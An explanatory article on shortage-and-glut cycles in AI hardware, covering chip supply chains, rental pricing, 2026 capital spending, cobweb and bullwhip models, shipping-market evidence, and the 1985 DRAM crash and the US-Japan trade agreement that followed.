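# Boom and Bust in AI Hardware: Prices, Consolidation and the Pace of Technical Progress

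## How AI chips are made, bought and rented

Boom and bust in AI hardware is a cycle of shortage and glut in the machines that train and run artificial intelligence. When demand surges, companies order new factories and data centres, which take years to finish. If demand has slowed by then, prices fall, builders who borrowed heavily can fail, and stronger companies buy their assets cheaply. Investment then drops for a while, which leads to the next shortage. In late 2026 the market is in shortage, and Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, cannot get enough supply to meet its customers' forecasts.

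Hardware markets went through booms and busts before AI. Memory chip prices crashed in 1985, long-distance fibre networks went bust around 2001, and cryptocurrency miners have twice entered and left the market for graphics cards. Any such episode has three distinct outcomes: price, the number of independent firms that survive, and technical progress. A common measure of technical progress is performance per dollar, the computing work a chip can do divided by its price. These outcomes need not move together. A bust could bankrupt half an industry while chips kept improving at their old rate, or it could spare every firm but leave them little money for research.

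### From design to data centre

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games. Nvidia designs GPUs but owns no factories to make them, so each chip passes through several industries before anyone can use it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes the main ones as oligopolies, with a few firms at each stage, high margins and barriers to entry. In design, Nvidia's American rivals are AMD and Broadcom, which also helps data-centre operators such as Google design their own chips. SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) estimates that a new GPU takes a few years to design and deliver, and a successor follows every 12 to 18 months.

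The design goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures other firms' designs, makes most advanced AI chips. In remarks reproduced by the trade site SemiWiki, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up its output. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said it takes more than five years to go from developing a technology to making it in high volume.

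A new fab for an existing process can come sooner. In October 2026 TSMC announced another fab in Tainan, Taiwan, for its 3-nanometre process (a manufacturing generation one step behind the newest). Volume production should start in the first half of 2028, according to Zhang Yaqi's *台积电法说会*, an account of that month's results call. That is less than two years after the announcement, though planning presumably began earlier. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* gives dates for three other 3-nanometre fabs: Tainan in the first half of 2027, Arizona in the second half, and Japan in 2028. Customers who want more chips than the existing fabs can make are mostly waiting for one of these new fabs to start production.

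Ordinary memory cannot supply data to an AI chip fast enough, so the chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, placed beside the processor. Micron in the United States and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make it. SiliconANGLE lists HBM among the goods that suppliers can make and deliver in a matter of quarters. That is the wait when a maker has free capacity, but the same article also lists HBM as currently in short supply.

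Advanced packaging mounts the processor and memory side by side on a shared base of very fine wiring. TSMC does this step too, under the name CoWoS. Wei said in July that tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed rival suppliers to take on some of the work. Packaging capacity grows faster than fab capacity because the main wait is for equipment. That wait is at least seven to nine months according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, and eight months according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Chen's forecast of at least 200,000 wafers a month comes from market talk. In September, packaging and the two newest fab processes were still in short supply, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of the available capacity, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay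 tight*.

Server builders such as Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Supermicro then fit the packaged chips into racks with networking, power and cooling, a process also measured in quarters. Building the data centre can be the slowest stage. SiliconANGLE allows a decade for permitting and building a new transmission line, substation and grid connection. Many sites need less time because operators can build where power is already available or install gas turbines, but a finished building can still sit idle for lack of transformers. TSMC checks the progress of the data centres its chips are meant for, including the buildings and racks, so that the chips do not end up in storage.

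Customers who rent chips also have to wait. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in March 2026, customers seeking new installations of Blackwell, then Nvidia's main line of chips, had to wait until June or July. Other customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

These waits overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. The scarcest stage limits output at any moment, because a chip can't work without memory and a rack can't earn revenue without electricity. When one shortage clears, another becomes the limit. SiliconANGLE concludes that bottlenecks delay the discovery of whether the market has overbuilt. Until the last one clears, nobody can observe how much capacity customers would take, or at what price.

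### Who buys and who rents

The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 65 per cent of the world cloud market, according to a figure cited by Carpinelli and colleagues. Meta builds on a similar scale, mainly for its own services. AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models and sell access to them, and have mostly rented their computing power. AI cloud companies, or neoclouds, are newer firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius whose main business is renting out AI chips.

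Hyperscalers supplied $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The remaining $47.5 billion came from AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, a group whose purchases had nearly tripled in a year. Nvidia does not break that group down, so the neoclouds' share of the revenue was at most 44 per cent, and probably less. Both figures include much of the laboratories' demand, because the laboratories get access to chips through these buyers.

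Cloud companies usually quote rent per GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, divides the rental market by length of commitment. The firm also helps arrange rentals, which gives it some interest in an active market but also lets it see privately negotiated prices that are never publicly listed.

The shortest rentals run for less than three months, and many are on demand, meaning that the customer starts and stops at will. The provider keeps its price fixed for these rentals, cutting it only if too many machines are idle and raising it only if they are all busy. Because posted prices stay flat for months and then change suddenly, occupancy is a better guide to demand in this part of the market.

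Smaller laboratories, AI start-ups and other companies rent chips on contracts of three months to about three years, at privately negotiated prices. SemiAnalysis considers one-year contracts the most sensitive measure of shortage because they reflect both ordinary customers' demand and overflow demand from the largest customers. Spot prices (for immediate, short-term supply) and contract prices can therefore indicate different levels of shortage in the same month.

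Most commitments of four to five years come from the big AI laboratories. A single deal may cover 50 to 100 megawatts of computing, or roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The neocloud can borrow against such a contract over the same number of years. Often a hyperscaler signs the lease, resells the computing to a laboratory and keeps a margin. The neocloud then borrows more cheaply because its tenant, the hyperscaler, has excellent credit.

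The length of the contract largely determines who loses if rents fall. An owner renting on demand takes the loss as soon as it has to cut its price. Under a five-year contract, the laboratory keeps paying the old rate, so the owner is protected as long as the laboratory can pay.

### Spending in 2026 and Nvidia's share

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as fabs, data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the four largest buyers' guidance for 2026 as of the end of October: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $135–145 billion at Meta and $170 billion at Microsoft, for a total of $720–740 billion. They spent over $210 billion of this in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027. Microsoft had lowered its figure by $5 billion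 since July because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

These totals are an imperfect measure of AI hardware. Amazon's includes spending outside its cloud business. More importantly, part of the increase pays for higher prices rather than more machines. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory, whose price has risen sharply, will account for 47 per cent of the big cloud companies' capital spending this year.

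The sums are smaller further up the supply chain. TSMC's budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion, up from about $41 billion in 2025, with 70 to 80 per cent going to advanced manufacturing processes. Nvidia builds no fabs, but it has to commit to purchases long in advance to secure capacity in other companies' factories. Its supply commitments were $95.2 billion in January 2026, according to its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. By July they had reached $279 billion, with most of the rise coming in a single quarter. Hudson Labs' *nvidia q2 2027 earnings* attributes the rise to long-term agreements for memory, manufacturing and data-centre infrastructure. In October the commitments stood at $390 billion. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8 per cent, which implies that the goods it sold cost about $29 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal more than three years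 of purchases.

Nvidia expects to use up these purchase commitments faster. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), management said that customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling next year, but that the company expected to grow only about 70 per cent because supply was short. The commitments are modest if the forecasts are right, but otherwise Nvidia may struggle to sell a great deal of what it has promised to buy.

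Nvidia received about 82 per cent of the combined data-centre and AI chip revenue of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom in mid-2026. SiliconANGLE gives quarterly data-centre revenue of $75.2 billion for Nvidia and $5.8 billion for AMD, and AI chip revenue of $10.8 billion for Broadcom. The percentage is only a rough estimate of Nvidia's market share, because Nvidia's revenue includes networking gear, AMD's includes ordinary server processors, and the total leaves out Chinese makers and much of the value of the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Nvidia's share may be falling. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to get a smaller part of TSMC's packaging capacity in 2027, and Amazon has been getting more of the 3-nanometre output for its own chips.

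### Useful life and three different prices

A company that buys a chip spreads the cost in its accounts over the chip's useful life, the number of years it expects to use the chip. A $40,000 chip adds $10,000 to annual costs if spread over four years, or about $6,667 if spread over six. The company pays the same cash either way, but with the six-year schedule it reports about $3,333 more profit in each of the first four years and then records a cost for two more years. Google told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centres seven to 40. People disagree about whether six years is realistic for an AI chip, and the question is a serious one for neoclouds in debt.

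Useful life also connects two of the three prices that people tend to confuse when discussing AI hardware. The purchase price is what a buyer pays for the chip or, more often, for a server full of them. The rental price is what a customer pays for an hour's use. If the $40,000 chip ran every hour for four years, the owner would need $1.14 an hour to recover the purchase price, before paying for electricity, the building or interest. Over six years, the owner would need 76 cents an hour. A rent of $1 an hour would therefore lose money over four years, but over six it would leave 24 cents an hour toward those other costs.

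Rents depend on supply and demand, so they can rise even as a chip ages. SemiAnalysis' one-year rental index for the H100, a chip from 2022, rose by almost 40 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026.

The remaining price is that of the model's output. Laboratories commonly charge software customers per million tokens, a token being a fragment of text about as long as a short word. SemiAnalysis put its own average at around $5 per million in a week of heavy use. This price depends on both the chip's rent and how many tokens it can produce in an hour. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and produces a million tokens in that time, software that doubles its output cuts the chip cost per million tokens to $1, while the owner still collects $2 an hour. Meta expects to improve the cost efficiency of its AI agent, Muse, more than tenfold within a year, according to a statement quoted by Fitzgerald.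 Chip rents could fall or hold steady as output gets that much cheaper, or they could rise if the lower price attracts enough new users, so a falling price per token is poor evidence of a chip glut.

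## Why chip supply overshoots demand

A company that wants to sell more chips has to commit to a new factory years before it knows what price the chips will sell for. The simplest guess is that today's price will last. If every producer makes that guess, they all expand during a shortage and all cut back during a glut, so each shortage leads to a glut, which leads to another shortage. Economists call this a cobweb cycle because prices and quantities trace a path like a spider's web on a supply-and-demand graph. The textbook case is pork, since a farmer chooses how many pigs to breed long before selling them.

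### The cobweb cycle in numbers

Suppose the price of a chip in dollars, P, depends on the quantity that reaches the market, Q, according to P = 12 − Q. Producers set next period's output based on this period's price, according to Q = 8 + b(P − 4), so each extra dollar in price adds b units to next period's output. The market is in balance at a price of $4, because producers who see that price make 8 units, and 8 units sell for $4 each.

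A brief surge in demand pushes the price to 6. If b is 0.8, producers respond by making 9.6 units for the next period. Demand has returned to normal by then, so the 9.6 units sell for only 2.40. Producers then cut output to 6.72 units, and the price rises to 5.28. The table compares this path with that of a more responsive industry, where b is 1.2.

| Period | Price if b = 0.8 | Price if b = 1.2 |
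|---|---|---|
| Surge | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 5.28 | 6.88 |
| 3 | 2.98 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 4.82 | 8.15 |

When the price is $6, which is $2 too high, producers make 2b extra units. Each extra unit lowers the price by $1, so the next price is 2b dollars too low. Each period therefore multiplies the price's distance from $4 by −b, and the price alternates between too high and too low. The price settles towards $4 if b is below 1, as at 0.8, but the swings grow if b is above 1, as at 1.2. If b is exactly 1, the price alternates between $6 and $2 forever.

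The price swings cannot keep growing for long. One more step in the right-hand column would give a price of about minus 98 cents, and real producers would shut down or run out of money well before that.

The size of the price swings depends on buyers as much as on producers. If each extra unit lowered the price by 50 cents instead of a dollar, the multiplier would be −0.5b, and prices would settle even in the more responsive industry, going from 6 to 2.80, 4.72 and then 3.57. The market for AI computing should therefore be steadier if cheaper computing attracts many new users than if users want roughly the same amount whatever it costs.

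Each period in this model is one lead time, the delay between ordering capacity and being able to use it. Peaks are two periods apart, so a three-year lead time would produce a six-year cycle.

### Would producers see it coming?

The producers in this example expect each new price to last, even though they have watched the price rise and fall. Anyone who noticed the pattern could build during the slump and sell at the peak, and if enough producers did so, the peaks would disappear. The economist John Muth made this objection in 1961. Producers who understood the market would know that a brief surge was over, expect a price of 4, and make 8 units, so the price would go straight from 6 back to 4.

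This is a good argument against a regular, predictable cycle, but it doesn't rule out gluts, because producers often can't tell whether a surge will last. Suppose demand has risen to P = 14 − Q and is equally likely to stay there or fall back. With b at 0.8, producers who weigh both possibilities correctly expect an average price of about 4.56 and make 8.44 units. If demand stays high, the price is 5.56. If it falls back, the price is 3.56, which is below normal even though nobody made a mistake. This glut is milder than the one in the table, where the price fell to 2.40, and it doesn't set off further swings.

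A chip glut could come from bad forecasting or bad luck. In *Cyclical History of the Semiconductor Industry*, Hutcheson (2026), an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, attributes downturns mostly to luck. He counts 14 since the market for integrated circuits emerged in 1963, or one every 4.4 years on average. He finds that excess spending on capacity correlates poorly with the severity of downturns, although many people in the industry believe it makes them severe. He blames the long lag between spending and output, combined with unexpected short-term swings in demand, and says that the trigger always comes from demand.

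The two explanations are closer than they sound. A fab that looks sensible while demand is growing becomes excess capacity if demand drops before it opens, so an analyst who measures spending before the drop may see nothing unusual. If Hutcheson is right, busts are harder to predict, because high spending alone would be a poor warning sign.

### Evidence from shipping

Economists have measured this kind of cycle most closely in shipping. Ships, like fabs and data centres, are expensive and take years to deliver, and their owners compete to sell a fairly standard service. Ships are also resold often, so there is a long record of what buyers thought they were worth at different points in the cycle. The Baltic Dry Index, which tracks the cost of hiring ships to carry bulk cargo such as grain and coal, quadrupled in two years and then fell more than 90 per cent in late 2008 (Kearns 2026, *Myrto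 Kalouptsidi*).

Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, tested whether shipowners buy at the wrong time. They compared bulk ships' earnings, used-ship prices and orders for new ships with owners' later returns. When earnings were high, used ships were expensive and owners ordered many new ones, but later returns were low. Buyers had apparently paid prices based on high earnings that did not last.

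Greenwood and Hanson argue that returns are low after a shipping boom because shipowners make two mistakes. They expect a rise in demand to last longer than it does, and they underestimate how many ships their rivals will order in response. In Greenwood and Hanson's estimated model, modest errors of this kind are enough to produce very large swings. Low returns alone don't prove that anyone was mistaken, since investors may knowingly accept less when interest rates are low and the outlook seems safe.

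The earlier example shows why rivals' orders are easy to neglect. Suppose ten equal firms make the 8 units between them, and demand has risen for good, so the price is 6. A firm that expands by a fifth adds 0.16 units. If it alone expanded, the price would fall only to 5.84 and the investment would look excellent, but if all ten expand by a fifth, the price falls to 4.40. Each firm can be right about demand and still lose most of the gain it was counting on. An AI cloud company that correctly predicts enormous demand for computing has the same problem, because its competitors can read the same forecasts and expand too.

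Kalouptsidi (2014), in *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping*, studied construction delays by modeling how owners decide whether to order or scrap ships. The price of a used ship reflects what its buyer expects it to earn over its remaining life, so she could estimate those expectations from sales records instead of assuming them. She then compared three versions of the market: one where delays lengthen when shipyards are busy, as they do in reality; one with a constant delay; and one with no delay.

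Prices fell as the delays shrank, but investment rose and became more volatile. *Time to Build and Shipping Prices* (Kalouptsidi, 2011), an earlier version of the work, found that shorter delays made prices less volatile and left shipping customers better off.

Delays complicate the cobweb story because they have two effects. They make prices swing more, since supply can't respond to a surge in time, but they also restrain orders, since an owner who must wait years for a ship can't be sure what the market will be like when it arrives. For example, *Average lead time for new bulk carrier orders have risen* (2025), from the broker IFCHOR GALBRAITHS, reports that the average wait for a new bulk carrier passed two and a half years in April 2025. This was the longest wait in seven years, partly because shipyards were giving their slots to more profitable container ships. The wait, high prices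 and an uncertain economy were putting buyers off. If chips behave like ships, building fabs and power lines faster would make computing cheaper and its price steadier, but would make orders for equipment more erratic. The bottlenecks that frustrate AI companies today may also be preventing some overbuilding.

Container shipping has also had a glut. Jeon (2017) describes how companies ordered many ships while world trade was booming in the mid-2000s, and received many of them after the 2008 financial crisis, when trade was weak. Many industry experts blamed the companies' inability to forecast demand, but few people in any industry forecast that crisis, so it is hard to say how much blame the companies deserve.

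Governments can also add to a glut. In 2002 China set out to become the world's largest shipbuilder by 2015, and it succeeded with the help of subsidies and generous loans. Kearns reports that Kalouptsidi found this support kept weak shipyards open and created excess capacity, while the long-term gains to Chinese producers were only 18 per cent of the cost of the subsidies. Several governments now subsidise fabs for strategic reasons, and those fabs may stay open when chip prices are too low for an unsubsidised fab to survive.

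A bulk carrier can work for decades, and next year's model is only slightly better, so an owner with enough cash can wait for the market to recover. But Nvidia releases a much better AI chip about every year, so a chip owner who waits three years for rents to recover will by then be competing with newer machines.

### How long a glut lasts

Unlike food, chips made during a boom can still be used the next year. How long a glut lasts therefore depends on how fast the existing stock wears out or becomes obsolete, and on how fast demand grows.

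Suppose customers need 100 units of capacity, the industry has 130, demand is flat and nobody buys anything new. If owners retire 20 per cent of the remaining stock each year, capacity falls to 104 after one year and the excess is gone after about 1.2 years. If they retire 5 per cent a year, it takes about five years. In general, the time in years is ln(1.3) ÷ −ln(1 − s), where s is the share retired each year and ln is the natural logarithm.

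About 20 per cent of equipment that lasts five years is retired each year, compared with about 5 per cent of equipment that lasts 20 years. A glut of AI chips should therefore clear much sooner than a glut of data-centre buildings or power lines. Growth in demand would shorten either glut. If demand rose by 30 per cent in a year, it would absorb the whole excess in that year even if no equipment were retired.

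Low rents don't necessarily make owners retire chips sooner. The owner has already paid for the chip, so renting it out makes sense as long as the rent covers the cost of running it. The $40,000 chip must earn 76 cents an hour over six years to recover its purchase price. If electricity and upkeep cost another 30 cents, the owner needs $1.06 an hour to break even. At a rent of 50 cents, the owner won't recover the purchase price, but switching the chip off would forgo 20 cents an hour. The industry has overcapacity when it has more capacity than buyers will use at a price that covers its full cost, even if every machine is busy.

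The companies that make the equipment suffer more than those that own it. Suppose customers need 100 units of capacity, the need grows by 20 per cent, and owners retire 5 units. The owners have to buy 25. The next year the need grows by 10 per cent, from 120 to 132, and owners retire 6 units, so they buy 18. Purchases have fallen by 28 per cent even though demand kept growing. In a glut, purchases can fall to almost nothing.

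The same arithmetic applies to the firms that sell machinery to chip makers. In the downturns that Hutcheson counts, the fall averaged 8 per cent for semiconductors and 20 per cent for chip-making equipment. He also finds that world economic growth slowed before every downturn, but it may also have slowed many times without one following, which would make a slowdown less useful as a warning. Downturns have become more frequent and milder over the decades, and the period since 2010 has been relatively calm, though Hutcheson warns against assuming that the industry has changed permanently.

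### Double ordering

In a shortage, chip producers may not know how much their customers want. Customers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to double order, meaning to order more than they need, or place the same order with several suppliers, and cancel the surplus once supply improves.

*Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply* quotes a description of the problem from 1924, in which manufacturers tell retailers that they can fill only 80 per cent of each order. A retailer who needs 90 units and expects the same next season would have to order about 112 to receive them.

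If every customer orders more than it needs to make up for shortages, the tactic stops working. Suppose customers need 100 units in total and the supplier can make 80. The supplier fills 80 per cent of each order, so next time the customers ask for 125. The 80 units now fill only 64 per cent of their orders, so they would have to order 156 to get 100, and so on. Orders have grown by more than half while real demand hasn't changed. If the supplier treats these orders as real demand and builds capacity for 156 units, it will be able to make 56 more than customers need.

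Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang's *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997) analysed this as one cause of the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than final sales and the variation tends to increase with each step away from the final customer. In one example, the orders a company received from its distributors swung much more than customers' demand, and the orders that reached the company's own chip division swung even more. The paper also mentions a common observation that the market for DRAM is much more volatile than the market for the computers that use it.

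*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, by the same researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes other causes that involve no exaggeration. Companies order in large batches to save on paperwork and freight, so their suppliers get bursts of orders with gaps between them. Discounts lead customers to stock up and then stop buying. Long lead times make these swings worse, because a company that waits longer for deliveries has to keep more spare stock, and it adjusts that stock whenever its forecast changes.

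Exaggerating orders can be rational during a shortage, because a customer that orders honestly while others exaggerate gets less than it needs. The supplier can reduce the temptation by allocating scarce goods according to past purchases instead of current orders, or by charging for cancellations. TSMC checks whether customers' data centres are really under construction, which serves a similar purpose because a customer can't easily fake a building.

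On Nvidia's figures, if each customer had inflated its forecast by 18 per cent, real demand would grow by about 70 per cent next year instead of doubling, and the supply Nvidia expects would be enough to meet it. There is no public evidence that customers have done this, and AI companies have plausible uses for everything they say they want. But buyers double-ordered Nvidia's graphics cards in an earlier shortage, and Nvidia bases its purchase commitments partly on what customers say they will need.

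### Debt and forced sales

Falling prices hurt every owner, but owners with debt may have to sell when others could usually wait, and their sales can push prices down further.

Suppose a company owns $100 million of chips and owes $70 million, and its lender requires the debt to be no more than 70 per cent of the chips' value. If chip prices fall by 20 per cent, the chips are worth $80 million and the debt is 87.5 per cent of their value. Without spare cash, the company would have to sell about $47 million of chips, nearly three-fifths of its stock, to repay enough of the loan to meet the limit. A debt-free company with the same chips would not have to sell any. Real chip-backed loans usually depend on rental contracts as well as on the chips, so the ability of the customers renting the chips to pay matters as much as resale prices.

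*Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity*, a 1992 paper by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, examines who buys specialised assets when their owners are in distress, a question that also applies to AI chips. The best user of an airliner is another airline. But when one airline is in distress, others often are too, for the same reason, and can't raise the money to buy. The aircraft then goes to an outsider who has less use for it and pays less. The price can end up well below what the asset would earn for its best user.

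Their argument also applies to booms. When every firm in an industry has plenty of cash, lenders can count on selling a borrower's assets at a good price, so they are willing to lend more against them. Debt therefore builds up in the years when resale values are highest.

The resale price of AI chips in a slump would depend largely on what caused it. The hyperscalers are obvious buyers, because they have data centres to put the chips in and far more cash than the smaller cloud companies. If the slump began because a few smaller companies had borrowed too much, the hyperscalers could buy their chips at close to full value. If demand for AI had dropped, the hyperscalers would have idle chips of their own and little reason to buy more.

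A forced sale leaves capacity in the market, because the chips keep running under a new owner who paid less for them. Someone who buys a new $40,000 chip for $16,000 needs only 30 cents an hour over six years to recover the price, where the first owner needed 76 cents. The new owner can profit at rents that would ruin competitors who paid full price, so one bankruptcy can put pressure on the next company. Bankruptcies may therefore reduce the number of firms quickly without clearing the glut any faster.

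### A model of linked technologies

The cobweb model describes one market, but AI hardware depends on many markets that affect each other. Better chips increase the demand for memory, and better memory makes the chips more useful. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models such links mathematically to see when they lead to instability. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply, as happened in the late 1980s.

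Their model represents technologies as points in a network, with lines between related ones. In their basic set-up there are ten technologies, each linked to five others on average. Four quantities change over time for each technology:

- Supply grows in proportion to investment and shrinks at a steady rate as old output decays.
- Investment grows in proportion to supply multiplied by demand, which stands for successful sales, and otherwise fades.
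- Demand grows towards a ceiling, the size of the market, and falls as supply satisfies it.
- The size of the market grows when demand for related technologies exceeds the technology's own demand, and never shrinks.

The two settings that matter most are the investment rate, which is how strongly sales attract new investment, and the diffusion rate, which is how strongly growth in one technology enlarges the market for neighbouring technologies.

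Roman and Bertolotti first examined a single technology with a market of fixed size. At investment rates below 0.001 in the model's units, supply dies out. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market settles down. Above 0.005, supply, demand and investment keep rising and falling in a regular cycle. As in the cobweb model, if investment responds strongly enough to good times, the market swings continue without any outside shock.

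Instability arises more easily when the technologies are linked. With an investment rate of 0.001 and an equally low diffusion rate, the network overshoots once and then settles. Raising the diffusion rate to 0.005 produces irregular booms and busts, most of them larger than the one before. This behaviour is mathematically chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to very different paths. When Roman and Bertolotti ran the model twice with starting levels of demand that differed by 0.01, the two runs soon diverged. Even someone who knew the equations exactly could not make reliable long-range predictions in such a market.

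The formula for a single technology suggests why diffusion can be destabilising. The critical investment rate, above which investment becomes destabilising, is inversely proportional to the size of the market. If the market grows fivefold, the threshold drops from about 0.005 to about 0.001, so a rate that was once safe can become destabilising. Networks in which a few technologies have most of the links become unstable sooner, because a boom in one of these hubs spreads to everything around it. AI hardware is arguably such a network, since much of it depends on Nvidia's chips and TSMC's packaging.

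The model leaves out much of what drives the cycles described above, including prices and debt, and it gives every technology the same settings. It also treats demand as something that is satisfied for a while and then returns, which suits goods that people use up better than chips that stay in service for years.

Roman and Bertolotti report that the chaotic phase eventually ends with demand collapsing to zero. This is puzzling because in their equations demand starts growing again whenever supply has fallen far enough, so it should always recover. The reported collapse may be a very long trough or an effect of rounding in the simulation.

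Roman and Bertolotti chose the model's settings to illustrate its typical behaviour rather than fitting them to data. They compared the resulting curves by eye with records of 6.1 million sales of non-fungible tokens (NFTs), tradable certificates of ownership for digital items such as pictures, between 2017 and 2021. Both the curves and the sales records show sharp, irregular booms and collapses. But many other models could produce similar curves, including a simple cobweb with random shocks to demand, and NFTs, unlike chips, need no factories. Roman and Bertolotti conclude that a new AI winter is plausible but not inevitable. To find out whether AI hardware is near the unstable region, someone would have to estimate the investment and diffusion rates from chip orders and sales.

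## Memory chips from 1984 to 2013

DRAM is the closest thing the chip industry has to a bulk commodity. One maker's chip works about as well as another's, so buyers choose mostly on price. A new generation that stores more on each chip arrives every few years and is named for its capacity. A 64K chip stores about 64,000 bits, a 256K chip four times as many, and a 1M chip about a million. The industry had five busts between 1984 and 2013: 1985, 1996–98, 2001, 2007–09 and 2011–12.

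### The crash of 1985

American shipments of small computers grew fivefold between 1981 and 1984, and chip makers expanded to match. *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* (Flamm, 1993) reports that Japanese makers more than doubled their investment in chip factories in fiscal 1984. In 1985 computer shipments fell by 8 per cent, and *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996) reports that the memory market shrank by 60 per cent.

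Prices started to fall in autumn 1984. In October, Micron, then a small company in Idaho, sharply cut the price of its 64K chip, and Japanese and American rivals quickly followed. A 64K chip sold for more than $3 in mid-1984 and less than $1 a year later. The price of the newer 256K chip also fell steeply.

Lower memory prices normally raise revenue. Flamm estimates that a 1 per cent price cut raises unit sales of a memory chip by about 1.5 per cent over the life of the product, so halving the price would multiply unit sales by 2.8 and raise revenue by about 40 per cent. Revenue instead fell by 60 per cent as chips got cheaper, so either demand must have dropped or buyers must have been much less responsive to price in the short run. A computer maker with unsold machines has little use for more memory at any price. This fits Hutcheson's view that demand triggers downturns, though the new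 Japanese factories surely made the fall in prices worse.

By October 1985 Intel, Mostek and National Semiconductor had all announced that they would stop making DRAM. Mostek went bankrupt, and most of the others moved to different kinds of chips. Texas Instruments and Micron were soon the only American companies still making DRAM to sell to others.

The Japanese makers stayed in the market, although they lost more money. Tech Monitor puts the losses for 1985–86 at $2 billion for American memory producers and a reported $4 billion for their Japanese competitors. Irwin thinks the Japanese companies could sustain losses for longer because many had a large bank as a shareholder. He also mentions the strong dollar and the American companies' problems with quality. A government study he cites attributes three-quarters of the fall in American chip companies' revenue in 1985 to weak demand and a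 quarter to lost market share.

Intel had brought the first DRAM to market in 1970, but by 1984 it had only a few per cent of sales. After the bust drove it out of DRAM, it concentrated its research on designing processors, which became one of the most profitable businesses in computing. Leaving also held back its manufacturing for about a decade, because it had used DRAM to develop new manufacturing processes. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) compares when Intel and the DRAM makers first used each process. Intel was two years behind in 1989 and three years behind in 1991. It caught up in 1997 by introducing a new process every two years while its rivals were still taking three.

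### The 1986 agreement and the shortage of 1988

In June 1985 Micron accused Japanese companies of dumping, in this case selling 64K chips in the United States for less than they cost to make. The American government then opened its own case on newer chips. To settle these disputes, Japan agreed in 1986 that its companies would respect minimum prices set by the US Commerce Department, and that it would monitor their prices in other countries. A secret side letter also mentioned a 20 per cent share of the Japanese chip market for foreign companies.

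The Japanese government had no direct way to control prices abroad, so it "guided" companies to cut DRAM output significantly in the first half of 1987 and to hold back investment in new capacity. Many companies evaded the rules at first, and the United States responded with 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods.

Computer sales recovered in late 1987, and by early 1988 buyers in America and Europe could not get enough memory chips. Tedium (2016) reports that the price of a 256K chip rose from $2.95 at the beginning of 1988 to $12.45 and stayed there for nearly a year.

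Flamm considers three possible causes, which could have occurred in any combination: producers may have misjudged demand and their own output, the government's guidance may have restricted supply, or companies may have colluded.

Factory lead times made a shortage likely even without an agreement. A new fab at the time took 12 to 18 months to build and another six to 12 months to reach reliable production. To have extra chips in January 1988, a company would have had to start building between the middle of 1985 and the middle of 1986. Those were the worst months of the slump, when most makers were losing money and several were leaving the business.

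The agreement still made things worse. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) used quarterly sales of every company that sold DRAM on the open market to estimate how the trade dispute changed Japanese supply. It estimated that, from mid-1987, the dispute had roughly the same effect as a 25 per cent rise in Japanese producers' costs for 64K and 256K chips, and a much smaller effect on the new 1M chip. That is a substantial restriction, but a 25 per cent rise in costs can hardly explain a fourfold rise in prices. The official minimum prices don't explain it either, because contract prices were well above them from late 1987 to late 1989.

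The evidence for collusion is stronger for 1989 than for 1988. In 1988 factories were running close to full capacity, so companies were withholding little output. In 1989 demand weakened, and companies cut production while prices were still far above the official minimum. Flamm asked one Japanese executive why he didn't cut prices to sell more. The executive pointed out the window at a rival's skyscraper and said his neighbour would do the same. Another source told Flamm about informal meetings where managers from each company had printouts of everyone's output and capacity. These are only anecdotes, and there are no good data on profit margins to test them against.

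American producers argued that Japanese companies had planned this from the start, selling below cost to drive out competitors and then raising prices. Flamm disagrees, because the successful joint cuts before 1986 came after politicians or officials had intervened to calm a trade dispute. The reported profits and losses are inconclusive. Irwin cites reports that Japanese producers made a windfall of $1.2 billion on 1M chips in 1988, much less than the $4 billion they had reportedly lost, but they had other profitable chips and later years in which to recover the rest.

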